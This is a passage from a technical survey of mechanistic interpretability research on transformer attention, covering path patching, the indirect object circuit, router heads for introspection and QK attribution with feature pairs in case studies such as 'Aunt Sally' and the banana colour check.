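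Gemma-2-2b chose the wrong option less often as $\lambda$ fell, and at $\lambda = 0$ the rate returned to its level without a cue. The result at $\lambda = 0$ is almost guaranteed, since no later token can attend to the cue, so the intermediate values are more informative. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the edit removed 75% of the errors that a wrong cue added, but it also removed 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%. The edit reduces the cue's influence whether or not the cue is right, so it would be a poor remedy on its own.

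They also asked whether post-training, which teaches a pretrained base model to follow instructions and answer in a chat format, creates this behaviour. The results for Gemma-2-9b depended on the format. In plain text, the base version followed wrong cues on 71% of questions and the post-trained version on 25%. In the chat format, the base version followed them on 2% and the post-trained version on 37%. The chat result suggests that post-training is responsible, but it includes only questions that both versions answer correctly without a cue, and base models answer few questions correctly in that format.

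Reweighting attention supports the view that the mechanism is already in the base models. In plain text, Gupta and colleagues scaled attention to the cue in six middle layers from zero to four times its normal strength. The cue's influence rose with every increase in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and with every increase except the last in the base version of OLMo-2-7B.

Post-training can still change how strongly a model uses the mechanism. Training for both Tulu-3-8B, which is based on Llama, and OLMo-2-7B ends with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers. Cues had more influence after this stage than before. To test whether attention explains the increase, the researchers chose $\lambda$, without looking at the answers, so that certain heads in one version attended to the letter of the cued option about as often as they did in the other version. The table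 shows how much of the difference in the cue's influence this removed.

| Version edited | $\lambda$ | Share of the difference removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, after RL | 0.85 | 51% | 30–100% |
| Tulu, before RL | 1.3 | 80% | 50–152% |
| OLMo, after RL | 0.7 | 139% | 111–172% |
| OLMo, before RL | 1.7 | 123% | 89–162% |

Values above 100% mean the edited version overshot the other one. The estimates are rough because they come from about 25 questions per model. They also missed the researchers' target of at least 60% in all four cases. Attention to the letter is an imperfect measure, because a head may attend to it when the model is already about to choose that option.

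A test on more questions gave a similar result and did not require choosing $\lambda$. The researchers ran each version with the other's attention patterns in the six middle layers, which moved the cue's influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. The same swap in each of 20 random sets of six layers moved it by less than 30%. Those sets excluded the layers already linked to cue-following, because an earlier set of controls had included one of these layers and produced large effects.

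The heads used to choose $\lambda$ account for only a small part of the change. Scaling attention in those heads alone moved Tulu's behaviour no closer to the other version's and removed less than half of the difference in OLMo. Matching one attention pattern therefore does not show that the behaviour depends mainly on those heads.

### Redirecting attention to a chosen position

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. Each prompt listed ten labelled words. The researchers either added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words or changed nothing, and asked the model to name the affected position or answer "none". The text was the same in both cases, so only the activations could reveal the change. They study introspection only in this functional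 sense and make no claim about awareness.

Across six sets of labels, the models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. These figures are for concepts chosen because the models located them well. Adding random vectors of the same size gave at most 7% accuracy.

To find the heads responsible, Zou and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token with its value from the run without the added vector. In each model, the largest drops in accuracy came from patching one or two heads in a single layer. They call these router heads. When they changed a word's activations, the router heads attended more to the token just after that word.

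To test this directly, the researchers added the vector at one word but redirected all the router heads' attention to the token after a different word. They did not change the value vectors, and they repeated this for every pair of different positions.

| Model's answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected position | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| Position actually changed | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
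| Another position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| "None" | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

In Qwen and Llama, redirecting the attention of one or two heads was usually enough to control which position the model reported. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which reported the original position more often than the redirected one for two of the six label sets. Other components in Gemma probably also carry the position.

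The models reported the new position even though the researchers had added nothing there. The heads therefore seem to pass on which position they read from, whether or not the added concept is there.

Giving one token all the attention is an extreme edit, and a head may never do this in normal operation. The edit shows that these heads can determine the reported position, while the earlier patching result shows that the models rely on them when their attention isn't redirected. Redirecting other heads in the same layer would help show how specific the effect is.

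Another group of 32 heads in earlier layers probably explains the many "none" answers. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads and found that they affect whether the model reports any position. Restoring the gate heads' outputs to their values from the unchanged run raised the rate of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. When the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with a change at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another, the models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of cases and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

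A knockout can also miss its target. The router heads read the token after the changed word, which must have picked up information about the change, so blocking the last token from reading the changed word would leave this route open. The researchers identified which edge to edit by first checking where the heads attended.

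## Tracing which earlier components set an attention pattern

Editing an attention pattern shows what depends on it, but not what produced it. In the indirect object task, the name movers attend to a different name when S2 changes, although the keys in the first clause stay the same. The name movers' queries must therefore have changed, but the pattern patches did not show which earlier components changed them.

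### How one head changes another

A head's output is one term in the residual stream, and later heads compute their queries, keys and values from that stream. Suppose a patch changes an earlier head's output by $\delta_i$ at position $i$ and by $\delta_j$ at position $j$. Ignoring normalisation and any components in between, a later head's inputs change by

$$\Delta q_i = W_Q\,\delta_i, \qquad \Delta k_j = W_K\,\delta_j, \qquad \Delta v_j = W_V\,\delta_j$$

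Researchers call these three effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Q-composition happens at the position that attends, and K- and V-composition happen at the position it attends to. Only Q- and K-composition can change the attention pattern. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* notes that without any composition, a model with several layers of heads would be equivalent to a one-layer model with the same total number of heads.

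The standard example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". A previous-token head in an early layer attends from "athan" to the "N" before it and records at "athan" that "N" came just before. A later induction head's query at the final "N" matches this record, so the head attends to "athan" and copies it. Without the earlier head's output in the key, the induction head could not find "athan".

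### Path patching step by step

Path patching measures one such connection. It has a sender, usually an attention head, and a receiver, such as another head's query. Wang and colleagues introduced it in the noising direction, with four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a second prompt that lacks the information under study, and save the sender's output.
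3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from step 2. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from step 1, and record the receiver's altered query, key or value.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

In step 4 the sender has its original output again, so any effect must come through the receiver. Freezing the other heads in step 3 excludes routes from the sender to the receiver through a third head. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs or normalisation, however, so a "direct" route can still pass through an MLP, but not through another attention head.

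The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way.

### Testing a whole set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method from single links to complete explanations. A researcher lists the paths from input to output that should matter, then feeds the original prompt to those paths and a different prompt to all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same.

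To give each path its own input, they write out the whole computation. A network with two residual layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ computes $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$, where $x$ appears four times, once for each path. Labelling the copies separately gives

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the researcher changes only $x_3$. The score compares the average change in output with the change from replacing the input on every path:

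$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change, unlisted paths replaced}}{\text{average change, all paths replaced}}$$

The two tests give different results when five identical heads decide by majority vote. Corrupting the link from one head never changes a unanimous vote, so the single-link test would find none of the five. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test, any three heads explain 100% of the behaviour, even though that set omits the other two. They warn that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete.

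They used it to check the usual account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They scored the account using the model's loss on ordinary web text, and a score of 0% meant it did no better than an account in which the two induction heads did not matter.

| Paths the induction heads may use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Current token for the query, attended token for the value, previous-token head for the key | 28.2% |
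| Also the same tokens as processed by other layer-0 heads | 48.6% |
| Also a window of three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also the attended token itself in the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The last two additions are that the heads seem to match sequences longer than a single previous token, and that head 1.5 also attends to words that tend to recur, such as "Newport", whatever came before them. The previous-token head is therefore only a partial cause of the attention pattern, at least on ordinary text.

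### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to build their circuit for the indirect object task. At each stage, they used the heads they had just found as receivers and searched for their senders. The second prompts again used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They averaged each effect over more than 200 prompt pairs.

| Receiver | Sender's position | Senders with an effect |
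|---|---|---|
| Logits | Final "to" | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name movers' queries | Final "to" | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | S2 | Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0; induction heads 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | S2 | Weaker duplicate-token head 0.10; weaker induction heads 5.8, 5.9 |
| Induction heads' keys | Token after S1 | Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 |

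These 18 heads and the eight backup name movers make up the circuit's 26 heads, in seven classes.

In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" (S2) to the first. Induction heads attend from S2 to the "and" after the first "John", because previous-token heads have written there that the preceding token is "John". Both groups write to S2 that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the final "to" to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, and copy this information to the final position. The copied information changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary".

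A path patch into the queries measures a change in the logits, which is only indirect evidence about attention. Wang and colleagues therefore also patched all four S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries at once and plotted the resulting attention. The name movers' attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John", as the account predicts.

"Interpretability in the Wild" does not run the corresponding patches into the name movers' keys and values. It argues that the values just copy names, and that the key at the indirect object probably contains little about the task because the name comes early in the sentence. The causal mask supports the second point, because positions in the first clause cannot attend to the repeated name later in the sentence. For the S-inhibition heads, the paper tests queries, keys and values, and finds that the values matter most and the queries have no significant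 effect.

### What the S-inhibition heads send

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from the name "John" or away from the position where it first appeared. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the first clause inverts the position information but keeps the repeated name the same. Replacing both names with random ones removes the name information but keeps the position information. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

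| Name signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random and inverted name. The position matters more than twice as much as the name. The heads mainly output a pointer to a position, so looking only for the name "John" in their output would miss most of the signal. The pointer probably encodes the distance between the two mentions, because lengthening the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57.

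The duplicate-token and induction heads appear to supply the position signal. Changing that signal in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The name signal may come from the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

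### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit did about as well without the negative and backup name movers and with fewer of the early heads, so this score cannot show that the list of heads is complete.

A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether both are affected equally. The circuit passed when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But an automated search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

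The circuit predicted a new kind of mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the one that introduces John and Mary. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

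The role of the MLPs remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP except the first without the model failing, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first together. Their path patches let effects pass through the MLPs, so some links in the circuit may depend on these layers.

A map of what sets a head's attention on one task may not hold on another, because the same receivers can have different senders. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kind of indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They then gave the model a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. On this task, path patches into the mover heads' queries identified heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which attend to the object in the question and direct the movers' attention. The inhibition heads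 were still active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, and patching them slightly improved the answer.

### Off-by-one addition: a link through the values

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used path patching to study how models pick up an unusual rule from examples. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the prompt "3+3=" should continue with "7". The comparison prompt contained ordinary sums, so its answer was "6". They kept the heads in Gemma-2 (9B) whose patching moved the model from "7" back towards "6" by more than 2% of the gap between the two prompts.

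Working backwards, they found three groups:

- Four consolidation heads in the last two layers appear to combine information before the answer.
- Six function-induction heads attend from the final "=" to the answers in the earlier examples. The strongest, 39.7, had an effect of 27% by itself.
- Eight previous-token heads attend from each of those answers to the "=" before it. They seem to record that the answer was not the expected one.

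The structure resembles ordinary induction, but the heads transfer a rule instead of a token. Replacing the outputs of the six function-induction heads with their outputs on ordinary sums lowered accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had almost no effect.

The traced links run into the heads' values, whereas in standard induction the important link is into the keys. As with the S-inhibition heads, the choice of prompts may explain this, because the function-induction heads probably attend to the same positions in both runs and only the content there differs. The experiment shows what these heads copy, but not why they attend to the earlier answers. Ye and colleagues suggest studying the heads' QK circuits as future work.

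The search also used prompts with only four examples, on which the model gave the off-by-one answer 33% of the time, while the ablation used 16 examples. The heads' large effect in the ablation is good evidence that the search had not found something specific to the shorter prompts.

### Deductive reasoning traces

In the studies described so far, the model gives its answer immediately. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that write out a chain of deductions, in which each step names a known fact, a rule and the new fact that follows. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models.

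Most tokens in such a chain are easy to predict. The models were mainly uncertain about which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. For each of these decisions, Nguyen and colleagues made prompt pairs that differed in a relevant fact or rule, and used activation patching to choose the five most important heads for each role. Some of these heads, mostly in earlier layers, read the facts and rules. Others make the decision at the token just before the choice appears.

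They then measured the links between these heads and kept the ten strongest for each decision. In Llama, for example, heads 11.12 and 12.3 send information about a rule's conditions to head 19.12. According to their equations, they corrupt the sender and, unlike Wang and colleagues, record the receiver's whole output and don't freeze the heads in between. A link may therefore pass through other heads, and it may reflect a change in either the receiver's attention or what it copies. Because they always keep ten links, some of the links in the diagram may be weak.

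The ablation results are stronger, although they test the heads and not the links. Zeroing the heads for all three decisions, about 3% of all heads, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to nearly zero in every model, while zeroing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Removing the heads also hurt performance on a general knowledge test more than removing random heads did, so they aren't used only for deduction.

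### Mediation and amplification

A sender may also affect the output through later heads while having almost no direct effect on it. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the components that connect a model's recognition of a sensitive request to its choice of response. The main experiments compared 120 politically sensitive prompts with matched neutral ones in Qwen3-8B.

Head 17.17 contributed less than 1% of the direct effect on the output and ranked 292nd among the model's 1,152 heads. Frank then swapped the outputs of ten candidate heads between the prompts in each pair. Head 17.17 had the strongest combined effect, with 1.13% of the gap in one direction and 0.34% in the other. Frank calls a head a trigger if it has an effect in both directions, and an amplifier if it comes later and mainly strengthens the signal.

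Removing head 17.17 lowered the output contribution of five of the six later heads tested. Head 22.7's contribution changed by −0.028 (95% interval −0.037 to −0.020). The corresponding removals lowered the contribution of three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. Frank interprets the partial reductions as distributed dependence, meaning that the later heads rely on head 17.17 to some extent, but it doesn't determine the response alone.

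This test leaves the rest of the network free to change, so the reductions may have come through MLPs or other heads. It also doesn't separate changes in the later heads' attention from changes in the values they read. Path patches from head 17.17 into each later head's queries, keys and values would distinguish these cases.

Nor can a fall in a later head's contribution separate mediation from amplification. In a mediated effect, the sender influences the output only through the receiver. In amplification, the sender already pushes the output in the right direction and the receiver strengthens the push. Suppose that the receiver adds 3 to the logit difference in both cases, and nothing when the sender is removed:

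| | Mediation only | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's direct contribution | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the receiver's contribution when the sender is removed | −3 | −3 |
| Change in output when the sender is removed | −3 | −4 |
| Change in output when only the link is patched | −3 | −3 |
| Change in output when the sender is removed and the receiver frozen | 0 | −1 |

Only removing the sender, with or without the receiver frozen, distinguishes the two cases. The S-inhibition heads are probably close to the first case, because a pointer to a position cannot raise a name's logit until a name mover uses it. In real networks, the direct and mediated effects may not add up to the total as neatly as they do in the table.

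### Too many paths, and where to stop

GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 possible links when queries, keys and values count separately. Testing all of these links is feasible, but testing every complete path through the model is not. At each of the 12 layers, a path can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip attention, which gives $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, before counting MLPs or token positions.

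Working backwards avoids most of this, since each stage needs at most 144 senders for each receiver. The cost is that a missed head also hides everything that feeds it. Testing one link at a time also mixes paths, because the sender's output already combines everything upstream of it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead follow a single path by passing only the change from one component to the next:

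$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

Here $\Delta m_a$ is the change in component $a$'s output, and $x_b$ is the normal input to the next component, $b$. The search starts at the logits and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the shorter one it extends. If two extensions have effects of +0.5 and −0.5, they may cancel and give the partial path a score of zero, so the search would drop both.

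With a threshold of 0.0001, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the components in the indirect object circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. Some of the disagreement may come from gaps in the original circuit. Claims about connections still need more checking, because two methods can agree on almost every head and disagree on how the heads are connected.

The threshold also affects which heads a study reports. Ye and colleagues later found that three heads with effects between 1% and 2%, below their cut-off, also helped implement the "add one" rule. In Llama-2 (7B), they treated a head with an effect of 2.12% as noise because its attention pattern did not fit any of their groups. Excluding a head for that reason makes the groups look more consistent than the measurements alone would.

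A "2% threshold" can mean different things. Ye and colleagues applied it to the size of the effect, whereas Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, however large their effects. Under that rule, their two tasks had 25 of 32 heads in common. A different cut-off could change that overlap even in the same model.

A comparison with chance is less arbitrary than a fixed percentage cut-off. A 2% cut-off on the swap effects would have excluded head 17.17 from Frank's results. Frank instead flipped the signs of the effects measured on the 120 prompt pairs at random 10,000 times, recalculating the combined score each time. None of the random scores reached the real one, even when Frank took the highest score among all ten heads in each draw. This check uses effects already measured, so it needs no further model runs.

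## Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

Path patching can show that one head changed another head's query, but not which part of the query matched which part of the key. Wang and colleagues had to build six versions of their prompts to learn that the S-inhibition heads mainly send a position rather than a name. Features describe the match more directly. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents an interpretable property, such as "this token is a year". Writing both vectors in an attention score as sums of features splits the score into contributions from labelled pairs, each pairing a property of the attending position with a property of the position it attends to.

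### What a frozen attention pattern leaves out

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs for Anthropic language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on one prompt, and each edge gives how much one feature adds to another's input.

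The edges add up only if features interact linearly, so Ameisen and colleagues freeze every attention pattern at its value on the prompt, as Elhage and colleagues did in their thought experiment. The graph then shows what the heads copied, but not why they attended where they did.

One of their prompts asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The attribution graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". This shows only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". The graph doesn't show the interesting step, how the model chose that option over the other two, because that happened in the attention patterns.

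Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless". The problem affects even induction, which researchers had already explained in two-layer models. The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show that the head attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it matched the current word.

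### Multiplying out the score

Suppose an autoencoder describes the residual stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$, $d_a$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Substituting this into the score $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ gives

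$$
\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_k}\, s_{ij} = {} & \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c \\
& + \sum_a f_a(i)\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\,(b + \varepsilon_j) + \sum_c f_c(j)\; (b + \varepsilon_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c \\
& + (b + \varepsilon_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(b + \varepsilon_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line contains the pairs of features. The second line pairs a feature on one side with the bias or error on the other, and the last line contains no features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this decomposition QK attribution. It is exact because the score is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

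As an invented example, suppose the final token of the World War II prompt has two active features, "answer expected" with an activation of 2 and "question about a year" with an activation of 3. The token "1945" also has two, "correct answer" with an activation of 1 and "year" with an activation of 2. Each term in the table is the product of one feature activation from each token and the pair's interaction strength, $d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_c / \sqrt{d_k}$.

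| | Key: "correct answer" (1) | Key: "year" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "answer expected" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query: "question about a year" (3) | 3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

Without the bias and error terms, the score is 6.0. Half of it comes from the term that pairs a question about a year with the "year" feature. If "1776" and "1865", which are also years, have the same "year" feature but no "correct answer" feature, each scores 3.4, and softmax over the three tokens gives "1945" a weight of 0.87 and the others 0.06 each. The largest term is equal for all three tokens, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect which option the head attends to. Without the two "correct answer" terms, each token would get a third of the attention.

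Kamath and colleagues first pass each feature's direction through a linear approximation of normalisation. Rotary position embeddings need a further adjustment because they add positional information that the residual stream may not contain. The expansion still works for any one pair of positions, but how strongly two features interact may depend on the distance between those positions.

Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have around a hundred active features per token. At that rate, the score for one head and one pair of positions has about 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

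### Which heads carried an edge

A list of matched features is worth reading only for heads that affected the answer. Kamath and colleagues find these heads by calculating how much each one contributed to an edge in the graph, which they call its head loading. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\ell_h = f_s\, f_t \left(d_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

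The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit maps the source feature's direction onto the target's, and $A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. A head that attends strongly but copies nothing relevant has a loading near zero. The loadings of all the heads in the layer add up to the part of the edge that passes through attention. The rest passes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

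This formula requires that no path between the two features contains more than one head. But transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of paths between them multiplies with each layer, as it does for complete paths through GPT-2 Small. With 12 heads per layer, two features five attention layers apart have $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible paths between them.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one attention layer. They tried three ways of doing this. One was to replace each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, whose features move between positions through combinations of heads. Another was to train autoencoders on each attention layer's output and keep transcoders for the MLPs. With both methods, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph.

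They therefore trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and computed the edges between neighbouring layers from gradients. However, these edges pass through the original nonlinear MLPs, whereas a transcoder replaces an MLP with features whose contributions add up. As a result, an edge may be hard to interpret, or be accurate only for activations close to those of one prompt.

Several heads in a layer may still share an edge. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from the same company, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that this is common. When they restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also looked worse on inspection, often attending between tokens with no apparent relation. If a match belongs to several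 heads jointly, explaining one head's score may misrepresent the match.

### Induction on "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to it partly because it is a name, and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. This is a looser match than in standard induction, where the heads would find "Sally" by matching the "Aunt" before it.

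To test this, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings between the two tokens and changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They made the change only in the heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. As the researchers lowered the strength, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This failure is fairly specific, since the edit removed the match that led the heads to "Sally" but the model still predicted an aunt's name.

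The test required steering roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that so many were needed because of self-repair by later heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. This result supports their explanation, although they left a closer study for later. It also means that an intervention on two or three heads could have failed even if the proposed match was right.

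They then asked how the information about "Aunt" had reached "Sally". Many edges connect an "Aunt" feature at the first "Aunt" to a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally", and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong ones. The attention scores of these heads come mostly from "first name" features in the query and from features in the key that are active on titles before a name, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads attend to the previous token, as a previous-token head does, but apparently find it at least partly by its content.

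Position probably matters as well. If a text contains several titles, the content match alone cannot identify which one belongs to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues did not study the effect of position here.

A longer name shows why one pair of features is rarely the whole explanation. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and "Aunt Mary" at the end, the model answers "Sue". Two matches contribute to the attention on "Sue":

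- "Mary" in the query matches "token after 'Mary'" in the key.
- "Name of aunt or uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key.

The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. If the head compared only one direction in the query with one in the key, two strong matches would also produce strong cross terms, so the table of terms must have a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues also found terms that pair the query's bias with general name features in the key, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

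### Choosing between options

Ameisen and colleagues had already found three features that are active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They guessed that the letter "B" first moves to the "1945" token. The final token would then attend to "1945" because of its "correct answer" feature and copy the "B", and later heads would use that copy to attend to the original "B" token. They also mentioned that the model might instead mark "B" and "1945" with a shared label and attend directly to the letter.

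QK attribution supports the part about the "correct answer" features. A fairly small set of heads carries the edges, and two kinds of terms dominate their attention scores. The first pairs the query's bias with "correct answer" features in the key, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The second pairs the same key features with query features that represent having to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency in prompts like this one.

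Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by turning down the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B, sometimes while also adding them to option A or C, and report that the tests validated it. Adding the features to a wrong option is the more useful test because the mechanism then predicts a specific new answer.

The analysis explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks 1945 as correct in the first place. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features at "1945" with "end of World War 2" features in the question, but error terms hide the inputs from other tokens.

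### Heads that check whether a banana is yellow

In the most surprising case, Kamath and colleagues studied how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found no clear evidence for the method they expected, in which the model first works out a banana's color and then compares it with the color in the question.

The "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both receive strong input from features at "banana". The two prompts differ in which heads carry these edges, and no difference in the inputs themselves explains the different answers. Concordance heads, as the researchers call them, carry the edges in the yellow case, and discordance heads carry them in the red case. A graph that adds all the heads together would hide this difference.

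The QK attributions explain why each set attends to "banana":

| Pair of features | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow in the query, banana in the key | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red in the query, banana in the key | Lowers it | Raises it |

The QK circuit itself compares the query and the key. A concordance head attends when they fit together, and its OV circuit then writes "plausible property". A discordance head attends when they conflict, and its OV circuit writes "discordant statement".

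In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues turned one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took larger steering values than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clash is enough to reject it. More simply, the model may be biased towards "No" on such questions, or the discordance heads may write larger vectors.

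The same heads respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when 6 replaces 5. At "23", query features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interact with key features for "5" or "6". The interaction with "5" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while the interaction with "6" does the reverse. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. It seems to check a property that the right answer would have, much as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying.

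The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide further evidence that does not depend on any autoencoder. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue raises the score when the query and key point the same way along the corresponding direction, and a negative one lowers it.

These case studies are detailed, but each is based on one prompt or a few variants, and the paper gives no success rates across many questions. It also labels heads by what they do on the prompt under study, with the caveat that they probably have other roles, so the labels need checking on other text. Since April 2026, outside researchers have had a public tool for this kind of analysis. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how the website Neuronpedia generates graphs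 for Qwen3-1.7B using replacement models from the group OpenMOSS. For each attention feature, the site lists the single features and the pairs of features that contribute most to where it attends.

### Competition between positions

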